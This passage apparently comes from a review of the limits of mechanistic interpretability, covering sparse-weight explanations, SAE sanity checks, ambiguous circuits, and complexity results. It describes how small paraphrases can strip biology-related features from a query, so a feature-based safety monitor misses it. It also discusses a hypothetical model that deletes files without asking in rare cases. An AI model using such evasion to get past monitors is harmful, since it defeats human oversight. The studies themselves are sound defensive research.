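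While Gao and colleagues explained a few tasks, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many weights can be explained, whatever the task. They set randomly chosen nonzero MLP weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded which predictions changed. They then gave the affected passages to a language model, which generated up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

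To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule $f$ applies. A second test kept the weight only where the rule does not apply. For a good rule, restoring the weight should recover at least 75% of the increase in loss in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and the rule may apply to no more than half of all positions. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.009, the recoveries are 80% and 10%, and the rule passes both tests.

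The table shows the share of sampled weights that had a passing rule. The first model comes from OpenAI's project. The second comes from a 2026 project by Drori, who combined a sparse core with a dense output layer and trained the model on simple stories. The other two models are dense.

| Model | Same text the rule came from | One new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
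| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most reliable because, to count, a rule must still work on text that the language model never saw. The abstract's figure of 12–31% for sparse models uses a less strict standard. On the stricter test, the sparse story model does about six times as well as a dense model with the same design. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss had a reliable rule.

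Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable of these networks have no reliable description of this kind. This figure leaves out the zero weights because they need no explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count them when they write that a large fraction of the parameters have explanations, which gives a much higher figure. In a model where 99% of the weights are zero, this method would give 99% even if nobody understood any of the other weights, and explaining 15% of those would raise the total to 99.15%.

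Some of the unexplained weights may have a clear role that takes more than one short rule to state, and a few affect the loss too little to measure reliably. The rules that pass predict when a weight matters, but not what it contributes or how it works with other weights. The low figures for dense models suggest that single weights are the wrong unit, and several groups are trying to break the weights down into learned components that might be easier to describe. Proofs also show that, under some definitions, no full explanation is possible.

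## When does a partial explanation mislead?

An explanation can leave out most of a network and still be right about the part it covers. Leaving out the model's other connections doesn't make the circuit for closing quotation marks less accurate. But a partial explanation can mislead when people use it to support a larger claim, such as that a model has learned a certain concept or contains nothing dangerous. That claim can be false even when the explanation scores well.

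### Readable features in a network that learned nothing

A probe could probably recover "Tuesday" even from an untrained calendar network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs have a similar problem. They copied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing the learned weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the originals and the copies, and scored 100 features from each SAE.

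To score each feature, a language model labeled it, then used only the label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated it. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control where each word got a new random code every time it appeared, the scores dropped to about chance. So features can score well even if the network has learned nothing, as long as each word has a consistent code.

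A short calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose that a word's vector is already a combination of a few features, $x=Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer of random weights $W$ turns it into

$$Wx=(WD)\,z$$

A random linear layer $W$ changes the features' directions but leaves the same few features active, so an SAE can find the new directions. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can also preserve this sparse structure and even strengthen it. They don't yet know whether preserving or strengthening it explains the results for language models.

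The features did differ in kind. For each feature, the researchers measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token has $H=0$, and one that responds equally to eight has $H=3$. In trained models, $H$ rose in deeper layers. In random models it stayed low, because most features responded to one token or a few. For example, one feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and the language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read only the label might think that this network had a concept of authority. (Simon and Zou's scrambled protein model likewise produced features for single amino acids but none for binding sites.)

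Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score for labels is evidence of learning only if a copy of the same model with random weights scores much lower. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models.

Another test leaves the language model intact and puts the random numbers in the SAE. Before running it, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation vector combined about 20 of them. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, a popular type of SAE, explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features.

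Of the four types they tested, only TopK did well, finding 99.9% of the directions. But the researchers had set how many features it used at a time, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes another artificial test in which TopK found 98.4% of the features when it used 20 at a time and 23.4% when it used 50.

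Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the language model Gemma 2 2B and limited what some of them could learn. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the part that decides which inputs activate each feature stayed random, apart from a threshold. In a milder, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

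The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the ordinary ones. They explained 79% of the variance instead of 85%, and their labels were 87% accurate instead of 90%. When the researchers used a single feature to detect a concept, such as a text's language, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On a test of editing facts, they were 0.73 and 0.72. (A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians.)

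However, the soft-frozen version is not very random. Because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, each direction can have a trained component as large as 0.6. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The strictly frozen versions explained only about 60% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.63 on editing. Random directions mainly undermine the concept test. In one comparison, the SAE with frozen directions scored 0.70 on it, the same as the ordinary SAE. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a researcher can often find one that happens to track the concept.

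If the tests can't tell good SAEs from poor ones, people who use them to improve SAEs may be following noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and changed only the random seed. If the five scores have standard deviation $s$, two single runs have to differ by about

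$$2.78\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.9\,s$$

before the difference is reliable. For label accuracy this comes to 0.016, about half the gap between the ordinary and soft-frozen SAEs. For targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing features can damage one classifier but spare its neighbours, one setting had an average score of 0.094 and needed a difference of 0.083.

That test had a worse fault, which it shared with spurious correlation removal, a test of how far removing features can correct a classifier that researchers have deliberately biased. When either test removed 500 features, its scores fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. The most reliable test measured concept detection across 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. Even so, Chanin could confidently tell four variants of one design apart on only 7 of 34 measures. Four of those 7 measure reconstruction,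 which Korznikov and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to whether the features are right.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

A trained network may contain real structure that researchers can describe in more than one way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that had learned to track whether a sequence so far contains an odd or even number of 1s. For every possible set $S$ of units in each network, the researchers replaced the activations with those from another sequence and recorded how often the swap carried the odd-or-even information across. If $\mu_S$ is that success rate, the size of the circuit is

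$$M=\min\{\,|S| : \mu_S>0.9\,\}$$

All 30 networks were 100% accurate, so their outputs would not have revealed that their smallest circuits differed in size. The smallest circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

A single network can also support several explanations. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for explanations in two ways. When they looked for a circuit first, they found several that reproduced the behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the activations, several passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

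Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The calendar network might find "three days after Tuesday" by going forward three days or by going back four. The two numbers always add up to seven, so a swap that changes one also changes the other, and no experiment of this kind can distinguish the two explanations. This doesn't matter, because they make the same prediction about every question. The ambiguity matters when two explanations make the same predictions for the tested inputs but different predictions for others. Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique, and point to a framework based on several complementary kinds of evidence.

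The number of explanations that fit also depends on how freely a researcher may translate between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if the translation is unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

The calendar network shows how the trick works. Take a late layer, where the network has already worked out the answer, and suppose someone claims that this layer still keeps the starting day $a$ and the offset $b$ as separate variables. The activation vectors for the 49 questions will usually still differ a little, so the researcher can write a table $\varphi$ that assigns each vector its own pair $(a,b)$. To change the starting day to $a'$, the researcher looks up

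$$h_{\text{new}}=\varphi^{-1}(a',b)$$

and inserts that vector. The network then gives the right answer for $a'+b$, so the claim passes every test. But the researcher has only inserted the complete activations from another question. A suitable table would let many other algorithms with the right answers pass too.

Restricting the translation to linear functions rules out most such tables, but it assumes that the network stores its variables as directions or flat subspaces. A linear translation can therefore miss variables that the network stores in other ways. With fewer restrictions, a translation can seem to find a variable that the network doesn't use. Researchers can guard against such false findings by choosing the form of the translation in advance, testing it on new inputs, and checking that it doesn't work just as well on an untrained network.

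Linear edits can mislead too. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case from 2024 in which a patch worked by a route that the model did not normally use. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1. Direction $u$ records a concept, but no later layer reads it. Direction $w$ affects the output but normally stays at zero. Let two prompts have the activations $h_1=-u$ and $h_2=u$, and patch from the second into the first along the mixed direction $p=(u+w)/\sqrt2$. The result is

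$$h_1+\big(p^\top(h_2-h_1)\big)\,p=-u+(u+w)=w$$

The value along $w$ has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes, and the researcher may conclude that the model uses $p$ to represent the concept. Patching along $u$ alone would not change the output, because nothing reads $u$, and neither would patching along $w$ alone, because both prompts have zero there. Running these two patches as well would expose the mistake.

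People can also read too much into a single component. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that learned to match brackets, where "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. A programmer would keep a list of the brackets that are still open and check each closing bracket against the last one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last open bracket.

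Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can predict perfectly with very different attention patterns. Their proof assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth of nesting. Inserting a matched pair such as "()" earlier in the text must not change what can come next, so the contributions of its two brackets have to cancel. If $s(k,q)$ is the attention score that position $q$ gives to bracket $k$, this requires

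$$s(\text{open},q)-s(\text{close},q)=\text{the same value for every closing bracket } q$$

for each matching pair. Equal attention to every bracket satisfies this, since all the differences are zero. Let an opening bracket add $v$ to the total and its partner add $-v$. After "[()", the round brackets cancel and only the contribution of "[" remains, so the model can predict "]". Because $v$ also depends on depth, the total shows the order in which the open brackets must close. Someone who looked only at the uniform attention would see no sign of this.

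Researchers found that transformers with at least 97% accuracy on a bracket-matching task typically did not attend to the last open bracket. They also proved that deleting weights from a larger random transformer can approximate a given one, so even a component that looks random may belong to a working solution. These results count against reading an algorithm from one attention pattern or weight matrix, but not against circuit analysis, which examines how components work together. In this case, testing whether matched pairs of brackets cancel was more informative than looking at the attention. Models whose attention came closer to this balance condition generalised better, and training models to satisfy it helped them with longer sequences.

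### When a replacement model differs from the original

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model matches the original exactly on one prompt because they add corrections for its errors on that prompt, so the match isn't guaranteed on a slightly different one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how much rewording a sentence can change the strongest features of SAEs and transcoders.

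They reworded each sentence in three ways, ranging from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model rewrite the whole sentence. They then searched the region of activation space spanned by the reworded versions for the point that kept the fewest of the original sentence's 20 strongest features. The table shows the overlap between the two sets of features (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one), averaged over layers.

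| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, full rewrite | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.78 means that about 17 or 18 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means that fewer than five did.

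One study used a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment available online. In Gemma 2, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology, including mould growth and cell processes. The researchers changed "someone" to "somebody", searched the resulting region, and found a point where more general features, such as research methods, had replaced all four biological ones in the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have missed the biological meaning.

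These figures are worst cases, not averages over ordinary rewording. The search can also end at a point between the activations of several sentences, and Ladner and Althoff don't show that any real sentence produces the activations in the "culture" example. The changes may partly come from the original model, since a faithful replacement should show different features when the model's computation changes. GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced only one word.

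A stable set of features would not prove that a replacement is faithful either, since an SAE with the same 20 features always on top would score a perfect 1. So Ladner and Althoff also measured the error directly. For a transcoder, they looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\max_i\left|\text{MLP}(h)_i-\text{TC}(h)_i\right|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the region}$$

where $i$ runs over the entries of the output. An attack that finds a large error shows that $\delta$ must be at least that big. A verification program that tracks the whole region through the calculation proves an upper limit. In GPT-2, both limits grew in later layers, so the replacements really do become less accurate there.

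Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE for one GPT-2 layer, penalising errors across the whole region instead of only at the original activations. The proven limit on the error fell by about 90%, and the SAE used about 14 features at a time on average, 81% fewer than before. Even so, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. The true number may be higher, because the proof guarantees a feature's place only if fewer than 20 others could ever reach its lowest possible value, and it counts others even if they could never do so at the same time. Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining changes to GPT-2 itself, which is plausible but hard to confirm with such a loose guarantee.

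The verification covers one layer at a time, mostly in GPT-2. Combining the layers into a proof about a whole model would require verifying larger regions, about five times larger for that SAE.

A replacement's errors can also distort experiments on the original model. If $h$ is an activation vector, an SAE reconstructs it as $Dz$ with some error $e$. A researcher who changes the features to $z'$ and inserts $Dz'$ also deletes $e$. Suppose that this lowers the score of an answer from 4.0 to 3.0, but that inserting the unchanged reconstruction $Dz$ already lowers it to 3.4. Then most of the drop has nothing to do with the edited feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error,

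$$h'=Dz'+e=h+D(z'-z)$$

so that only the intended change enters the model. The new activations may still be unlike any that the model normally produces, so the researcher also needs to compare the edit with others of the same size.

### What a search can miss

Suppose a company's model manages files, and engineers have an explanation of when it deletes them. The explanation correctly predicts the model's action in 90,000 of 100,000 requests. It makes no prediction for the other 10,000, and in 20 of those the model deletes the only copy of a file without asking. This happens when a request is marked urgent and involves an unusual file format. The engineers don't know about this and report that they have explained 90% of the model's behaviour.

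If $r$ is the share of dangerous cases, the coverage of the explanation is

$$C=(1-r)\,C_{\text{ordinary}}+r\,C_{\text{dangerous}}$$

Here $r$ is 0.0002. Explaining all of the dangerous cases instead of none would raise the total by only 0.02 percentage points, so a score of 90% gives almost no information about whether they are explained. The explanation may also cover fewer than 90% of the dangerous cases, because people usually build explanations from common examples and are more likely to leave out rare ones.

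SAEs have a similar bias because they are trained to reduce the average error. When Korznikov and colleagues let their artificial features vary in frequency, the most common appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. Learning the most common feature therefore reduces the average error roughly 20,000 times as much as learning the rarest, if both are equally strong when present. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but found almost none of the rare features. Three of them found only 7–9% of all the features, and TopK found 43%. Similarly, Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement model can be faithful by their definition and still have no feature for something unsafe.

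An SAE feature can be inactive even when the information it represents is present. For example, an SAE for the calendar network might have one feature for public holidays and another for Christmas. If the Christmas feature already encodes that Christmas is a holiday, the public-holiday feature may stay off, and a monitor that checks only that feature would miss Christmas. Backup mechanisms can also hide the effect of removing a part that the model uses.

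How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a dangerous mechanism, and let $s$ be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi=10\%$ and $s=90\%$, the probability falls to about 1%. If the mechanism lies mostly in the part that the method can't explain and $s$ is only 10%, the probability stays at about 9%. It is a mistake to use the 90% coverage of ordinary behaviour as $s$. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and this is one way that could happen.

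Researchers can estimate $s$ by planting known mechanisms in copies of a model and asking a team to look for them without knowing what was planted. But even if the team finds 20 out of 20, the true chance of missing one could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A mechanism that arose in training may also be harder to find than a planted one.

The company could also use the 10% that it can't explain, by making the model pause for review whenever the explanation makes no prediction. People would then review 10,000 requests and could stop all 20 harmful deletions, checking 500 requests for each one they stopped. To reduce that number, the engineers would have to explain more of the model's harmless behaviour.

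## What do mathematical results rule out?

Engineers who have explained 90% of a model's behaviour may need only more time or better tools to explain the rest, or it may be impossible by any method. Computer scientists have proved several theorems relevant to this question. Each depends on an exact definition of an explanation, and the definitions are often stricter than what an engineer needs.

### Questions about a single prediction

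*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tests the common view that simple models are more interpretable than neural networks. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions someone might have about a single prediction take less computation to answer. It then works out how much computation such questions take for different classes.

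Suppose that a bank approves a loan when

$$3j+2s+g\ge 3$$

where $j$, $s$ and $g$ are 1 if the applicant has a steady job, savings and a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. This is a perceptron, a linear model with a threshold. An applicant with all three scores 6, and the bank approves the loan.

The smallest change that would flip a perceptron's decision can be found by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and removing them in that order until it flips. Without the job, the applicant's score is 3, which is still an approval. Without the job and the savings it is 1, which is a rejection, so two changes are needed. The same ranking finds the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the others are. The job alone gives a score of 3, so everyone with a steady job gets a loan. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) adds the reverse problem of finding how much could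 change without affecting the decision. This applicant could lose both the savings and the guarantor and still get the loan.

One can also count how many possible applicants the bank would approve. In this example, it would approve five out of eight: the four with a job, and the one with savings and a guarantor but no job.

The ranking works because each input adds the same amount whatever the others are. A network with a hidden layer can make the same decisions by computing

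$$h=\max(0,\;s+g-1)$$

and approving the loan if $j+h\ge1$. Now the effect of one input can depend on another, since savings do nothing for $h$ unless there is also a guarantor. With three inputs, anyone can check all the combinations. With 100 inputs, there are about 17 trillion ways to change exactly ten of them, and a ranking may not lead to the right one.

Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons and multilayer networks with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that separate branches can rejoin. Complexity theorists sort problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, which in this case includes the model:

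- A problem is in P if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square.
- NP contains the problems for which someone with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". For example, it is easy to check a proposed change by running the model. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most researchers believe that no fast method solves them in every case.
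- In coNP, it is "no" answers that have quick evidence, such as a counterexample. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest there.
- For a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem.
- The #P-complete problems are the hardest of those that require counting solutions, and researchers generally think they are harder still.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
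|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do some $k$ or fewer inputs fix the decision? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs fix it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown inputs lead to "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The network is never the easiest of the three, which supports the common view of simple models. But neither decision trees nor perceptrons are always easier than the other. A set of inputs guarantees an approval in a decision tree only if it blocks every path that ends in rejection. If the loan tree checked the job first, then savings, then the guarantor, it would have two rejecting paths, and the job would block both. In a large tree, each input may block different paths, which makes it hard to find the smallest set that blocks them all.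 This problem is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, but it is easy for perceptrons.

Counting approvals, by contrast, is easier for a decision tree than for a perceptron. In the loan tree, the half of applicants who have a job are approved, and another eighth reach the second approving endpoint, so five eighths are approved in total. A perceptron has no such endpoints to add up, and counting its approvals exactly is as hard as it is for a network. However, a fast method can approximate the perceptron's count as closely as anyone likes, while Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for networks.

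They also found that these questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so the table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Using a finer measure, which treats the number of changed inputs as small, they showed that the questions are harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on a further unproved assumption about complexity classes and on a limit on how many digits the weights have.

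The comparison is between models of the same size, which may compute very different functions. For example, a decision tree needs $2^{100}$ endpoints to decide whether an odd number of its 100 inputs are "yes", so a method that is fast relative to the size of the tree is useless in practice. A decision diagram needs only 199 decision points for the same task, but diagrams also become enormous for some other functions. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition is the right one, and they point out that it covers only single predictions and worst cases. It also measures a computer's work rather than a person's, and a computer can rank thousands of weights instantly.

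### Finding the right circuit

The same difficulty appears inside a network. Barceló and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can represent any logical formula. Suppose the last hidden neuron of such a network outputs 1 whenever the formula is true, and the network's answer depends on that neuron alone. Deleting the neuron would then change the answer on any input that makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-complete problem. So probably no fast method can always determine whether a circuit agrees with the whole network on every input.

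Finding the smallest circuit requires a search as well as this check. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads, or about $2\times10^{43}$, even without counting MLPs or separate connections. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of the problem are intractable for multilayer networks, and that some are hard even to approximate. Fast methods exist for some less ambitious questions.

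Researchers still find circuits because they usually solve an easier problem than the one the theorems cover. They test a circuit on a sample of inputs, such as a few hundred sentences about John and Mary, and don't require it to be the smallest possible. So they have no guarantee that the circuit works for sentences outside the sample. Other researchers are trying to automate the search while keeping some provable guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

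### How long a complete explanation has to be

Someone with unlimited computing power could answer all these questions by brute force, but would still face a limit on how many behaviours short explanations can describe. A string of $k$ bits has only $2^k$ possible values, so explanations of $k$ bits can describe at most $2^k$ different behaviours. A model that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions could behave in $2^{1000}$ ways. Explanations of 100 bits can describe at most $2^{100}$ of these, or one in every $2^{900}$.

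This proves that most possible behaviours have no short explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular trained model has one of those behaviours. For example, there are $7^{49}$ ways to answer the calendar network's 49 weekday questions, but the correct one follows a very short rule.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well a model performs. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the AI.

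To make this precise, they count an explanation as completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any accuracy. They don't try to define interpretability, but assume that an interpretable explanation has to be short. The complexity of an output $y$ for an input $x$, written $C(y\mid x)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when it is given $x$. If $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the AI gives to $y$, and $\ell$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how it responds to $x$, then

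$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+\ell+2\log_2(\ell+1)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output. The first term is small when the AI performs well, because it then gives the right output a high probability.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. From the explanation, a computer can calculate the AI's probabilities. It can then use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords, so that $y$ takes about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ bits. The explanation and the codeword together are therefore enough to produce $y$, and they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does so. (The logarithm on the left pays for marking where the explanation ends.)

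Suppose the right answer to some question is a string of 1,000 bits with no pattern, so $C$ is about 1,000. Such strings are common, since fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If the AI gives this string a probability of one half, the first term is 1 bit, and the explanation needs about 980 bits, ignoring the constant.

But complex outputs do not always require a long explanation. Suppose the right output is a sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program. Even a perfect model can give each sequence a probability of only $2^{-1000}$, so the first term is already 1,000, and "every toss is fair" is a complete explanation. The theorem implies a long explanation only where outputs are both complex and predictable. Suzuki and Wang recognise this and prove that such environments exist, using one in which the output is always the same patternless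 string.

They can't measure whether human language is such an environment, because no program can calculate $C$ in general. They accept that the theorem would cause no difficulty if someone found a short program that matched the true relation between inputs and outputs, but they consider this unlikely because programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived. This is a reasonable guess about language, but it is not part of the proof.

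For a single question, the bound is also modest. A program can contain the answer, so $C$ is never much more than the answer's length, and a 1,000-bit answer can't require an explanation much longer than 1,000 bits, or about 140 characters. The bound is much higher for a large batch of questions taken together. A complete explanation of a chatbot, with a short addition about taking the questions in turn, also explains how it answers the whole batch. It therefore has to account for the predictable information in all of the answers together.

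Any model's code and weights are already a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone who read English around the clock would take in about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, it would take 14 years to read the 56 billion bits in a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. Their theorem doesn't show that the shortest faithful explanation is anywhere near that long, since the weights may be highly redundant.

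A long explanation can still be useful. The paper argues that a long explanation with a regular pattern is no exception to its rule, because the pattern would allow a shorter version. That is true of "01" repeated a million times. But encyclopedias are far too long to read through, and people use them by looking up the entry they need. The theorem doesn't rule out an explanation of a language model that works the same way.

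Researchers can avoid the limit by giving up one of the four conditions. With Rudin's rule lists, for example, the condition given up is a complex environment. Explaining a model's internals instead of its outputs doesn't avoid the limit, because the proof still works if the internal values count as part of the output.

Suzuki and Wang would usually give up complete faithfulness. Their theorem has nothing to say about explanations that are nearly faithful, and they leave that case to future work. The difference can be very large. Imagine a model that answers a million yes-or-no questions and follows a one-sentence rule on all but 10,000 of them, with no pattern to the exceptions. Describing which questions are exceptions takes about

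$$\log_2\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000}\approx 81{,}000$$

bits, so a complete explanation must be at least roughly that long. The one-sentence rule alone is right 99% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the exceptions are, as with the model that deleted files.

A second result by Suzuki and Wang is more encouraging. They show that a simple model can perform almost perfectly even when the true relation between inputs and outputs is arbitrarily complicated. In their construction, the true probabilities differ slightly from those given by a simple formula on just two outputs, one of which takes a very long program to describe. Specifying the exact probabilities requires describing that output, but the simple formula performs almost as well without doing so. A complicated relation therefore doesn't always require a complicated model, or a complicated explanation of that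 model.

### What credit scores can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved another group of theorems, which limit attribution methods such as SHAP that divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The theorems cover methods that meet two conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a reference input (or an average over several). If one model is the sum of two others, its credits must also be the sums of theirs. Both conditions are met by SHAP and by integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from the reference input to the actual one.

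For model classes as flexible as neural networks, the researchers showed that someone who uses such credits to infer how the model behaves near an input may do no better than guessing. Two models with one input each show how this can happen:

$$f_1(x)=2x,\qquad f_2(x)=6x-8x^2$$

Both functions give 0 at the reference input $x=0$ and 1 at $x=0.5$. Since there is only one input, it has to receive all the credit, which is 1 for both functions. But at $x=0.5$ the first function has slope 2 and the second has slope −2, so a loan applicant told only this value could not tell whether raising $x$ would help or hurt. Running the model at $x=0.6$ would answer the question, because the first function gives 1.2 there and the second gives 0.72.

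So these methods can fail at a task that a few extra runs of the model would solve. The theorems don't show that SHAP always fails, and a user who knows that the model is linear can learn a lot from SHAP's credits. Suzuki and Wang note that the theorems also don't apply to explanations in general, so they leave open what someone could learn from a circuit or the weights.

### Hard cases and trained networks

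A proof that a problem is NP-complete concerns the hardest cases. Chip designers routinely solve very large instances of NP-complete problems because the formulas in their work have structure that a good program can exploit. Trained networks may also have structure that makes them easier to analyse. Gradient descent doesn't pick networks at random, and the networks that learned modular addition used a regular method that people could write down. But nobody has proved that training generally produces networks that are easy to analyse, and people can deliberately build networks that resist analysis.

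Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect structure inside neural networks. Training data contain regularities from the world, and a network that does well on new data must have captured some of them, because memorised answers would not help there. They conclude that such a network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, in the steps by which it computes an output from its learned representations. They think interpretability should extract this explanation, and they judge a proposed explanation by how closely its steps match the network's.

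This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem. It supports the idea that there is an explanation to find, at least in networks that generalise, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may also rely on memorised answers or a collection of unreliable shortcuts. Researchers may also be unable to tell when they have found the network's own explanation, since several can pass the same tests. The argument gives less reason to think that people would understand the explanation. It treats structure as compressibility, meaning that a shorter description can reproduce the same observations, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. A network could likewise compress a huge amount of text into billions of weights that nobody could understand.

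They therefore state the further assumption separately, as the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour, provided that the intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The principle allows people as much time as they need, along with notes, tools and good explanations. It would fail if networks depended heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect the output but nobody could translate into human terms.

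Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave the complexity class undefined. Until someone defines it, the strong form is hard to test, because a defender could explain any failure by saying that the network belonged to a different class. The weak form needs a measure of "most". They also cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. This fits well with Suzuki and Wang's theorem, which applies when the explanation has to be exact.

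Eric Neyman, of the Alignment Research Center, proposed a more precise conjecture in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, which are logical circuits that turn each string of bits into a different string of the same length. Take a circuit that works on strings of $3n$ bits, and suppose that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. For a random circuit, this would be an astonishing accident. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing such an output, so one would expect about

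$$2^{2n}\times2^{-n}=2^n$$

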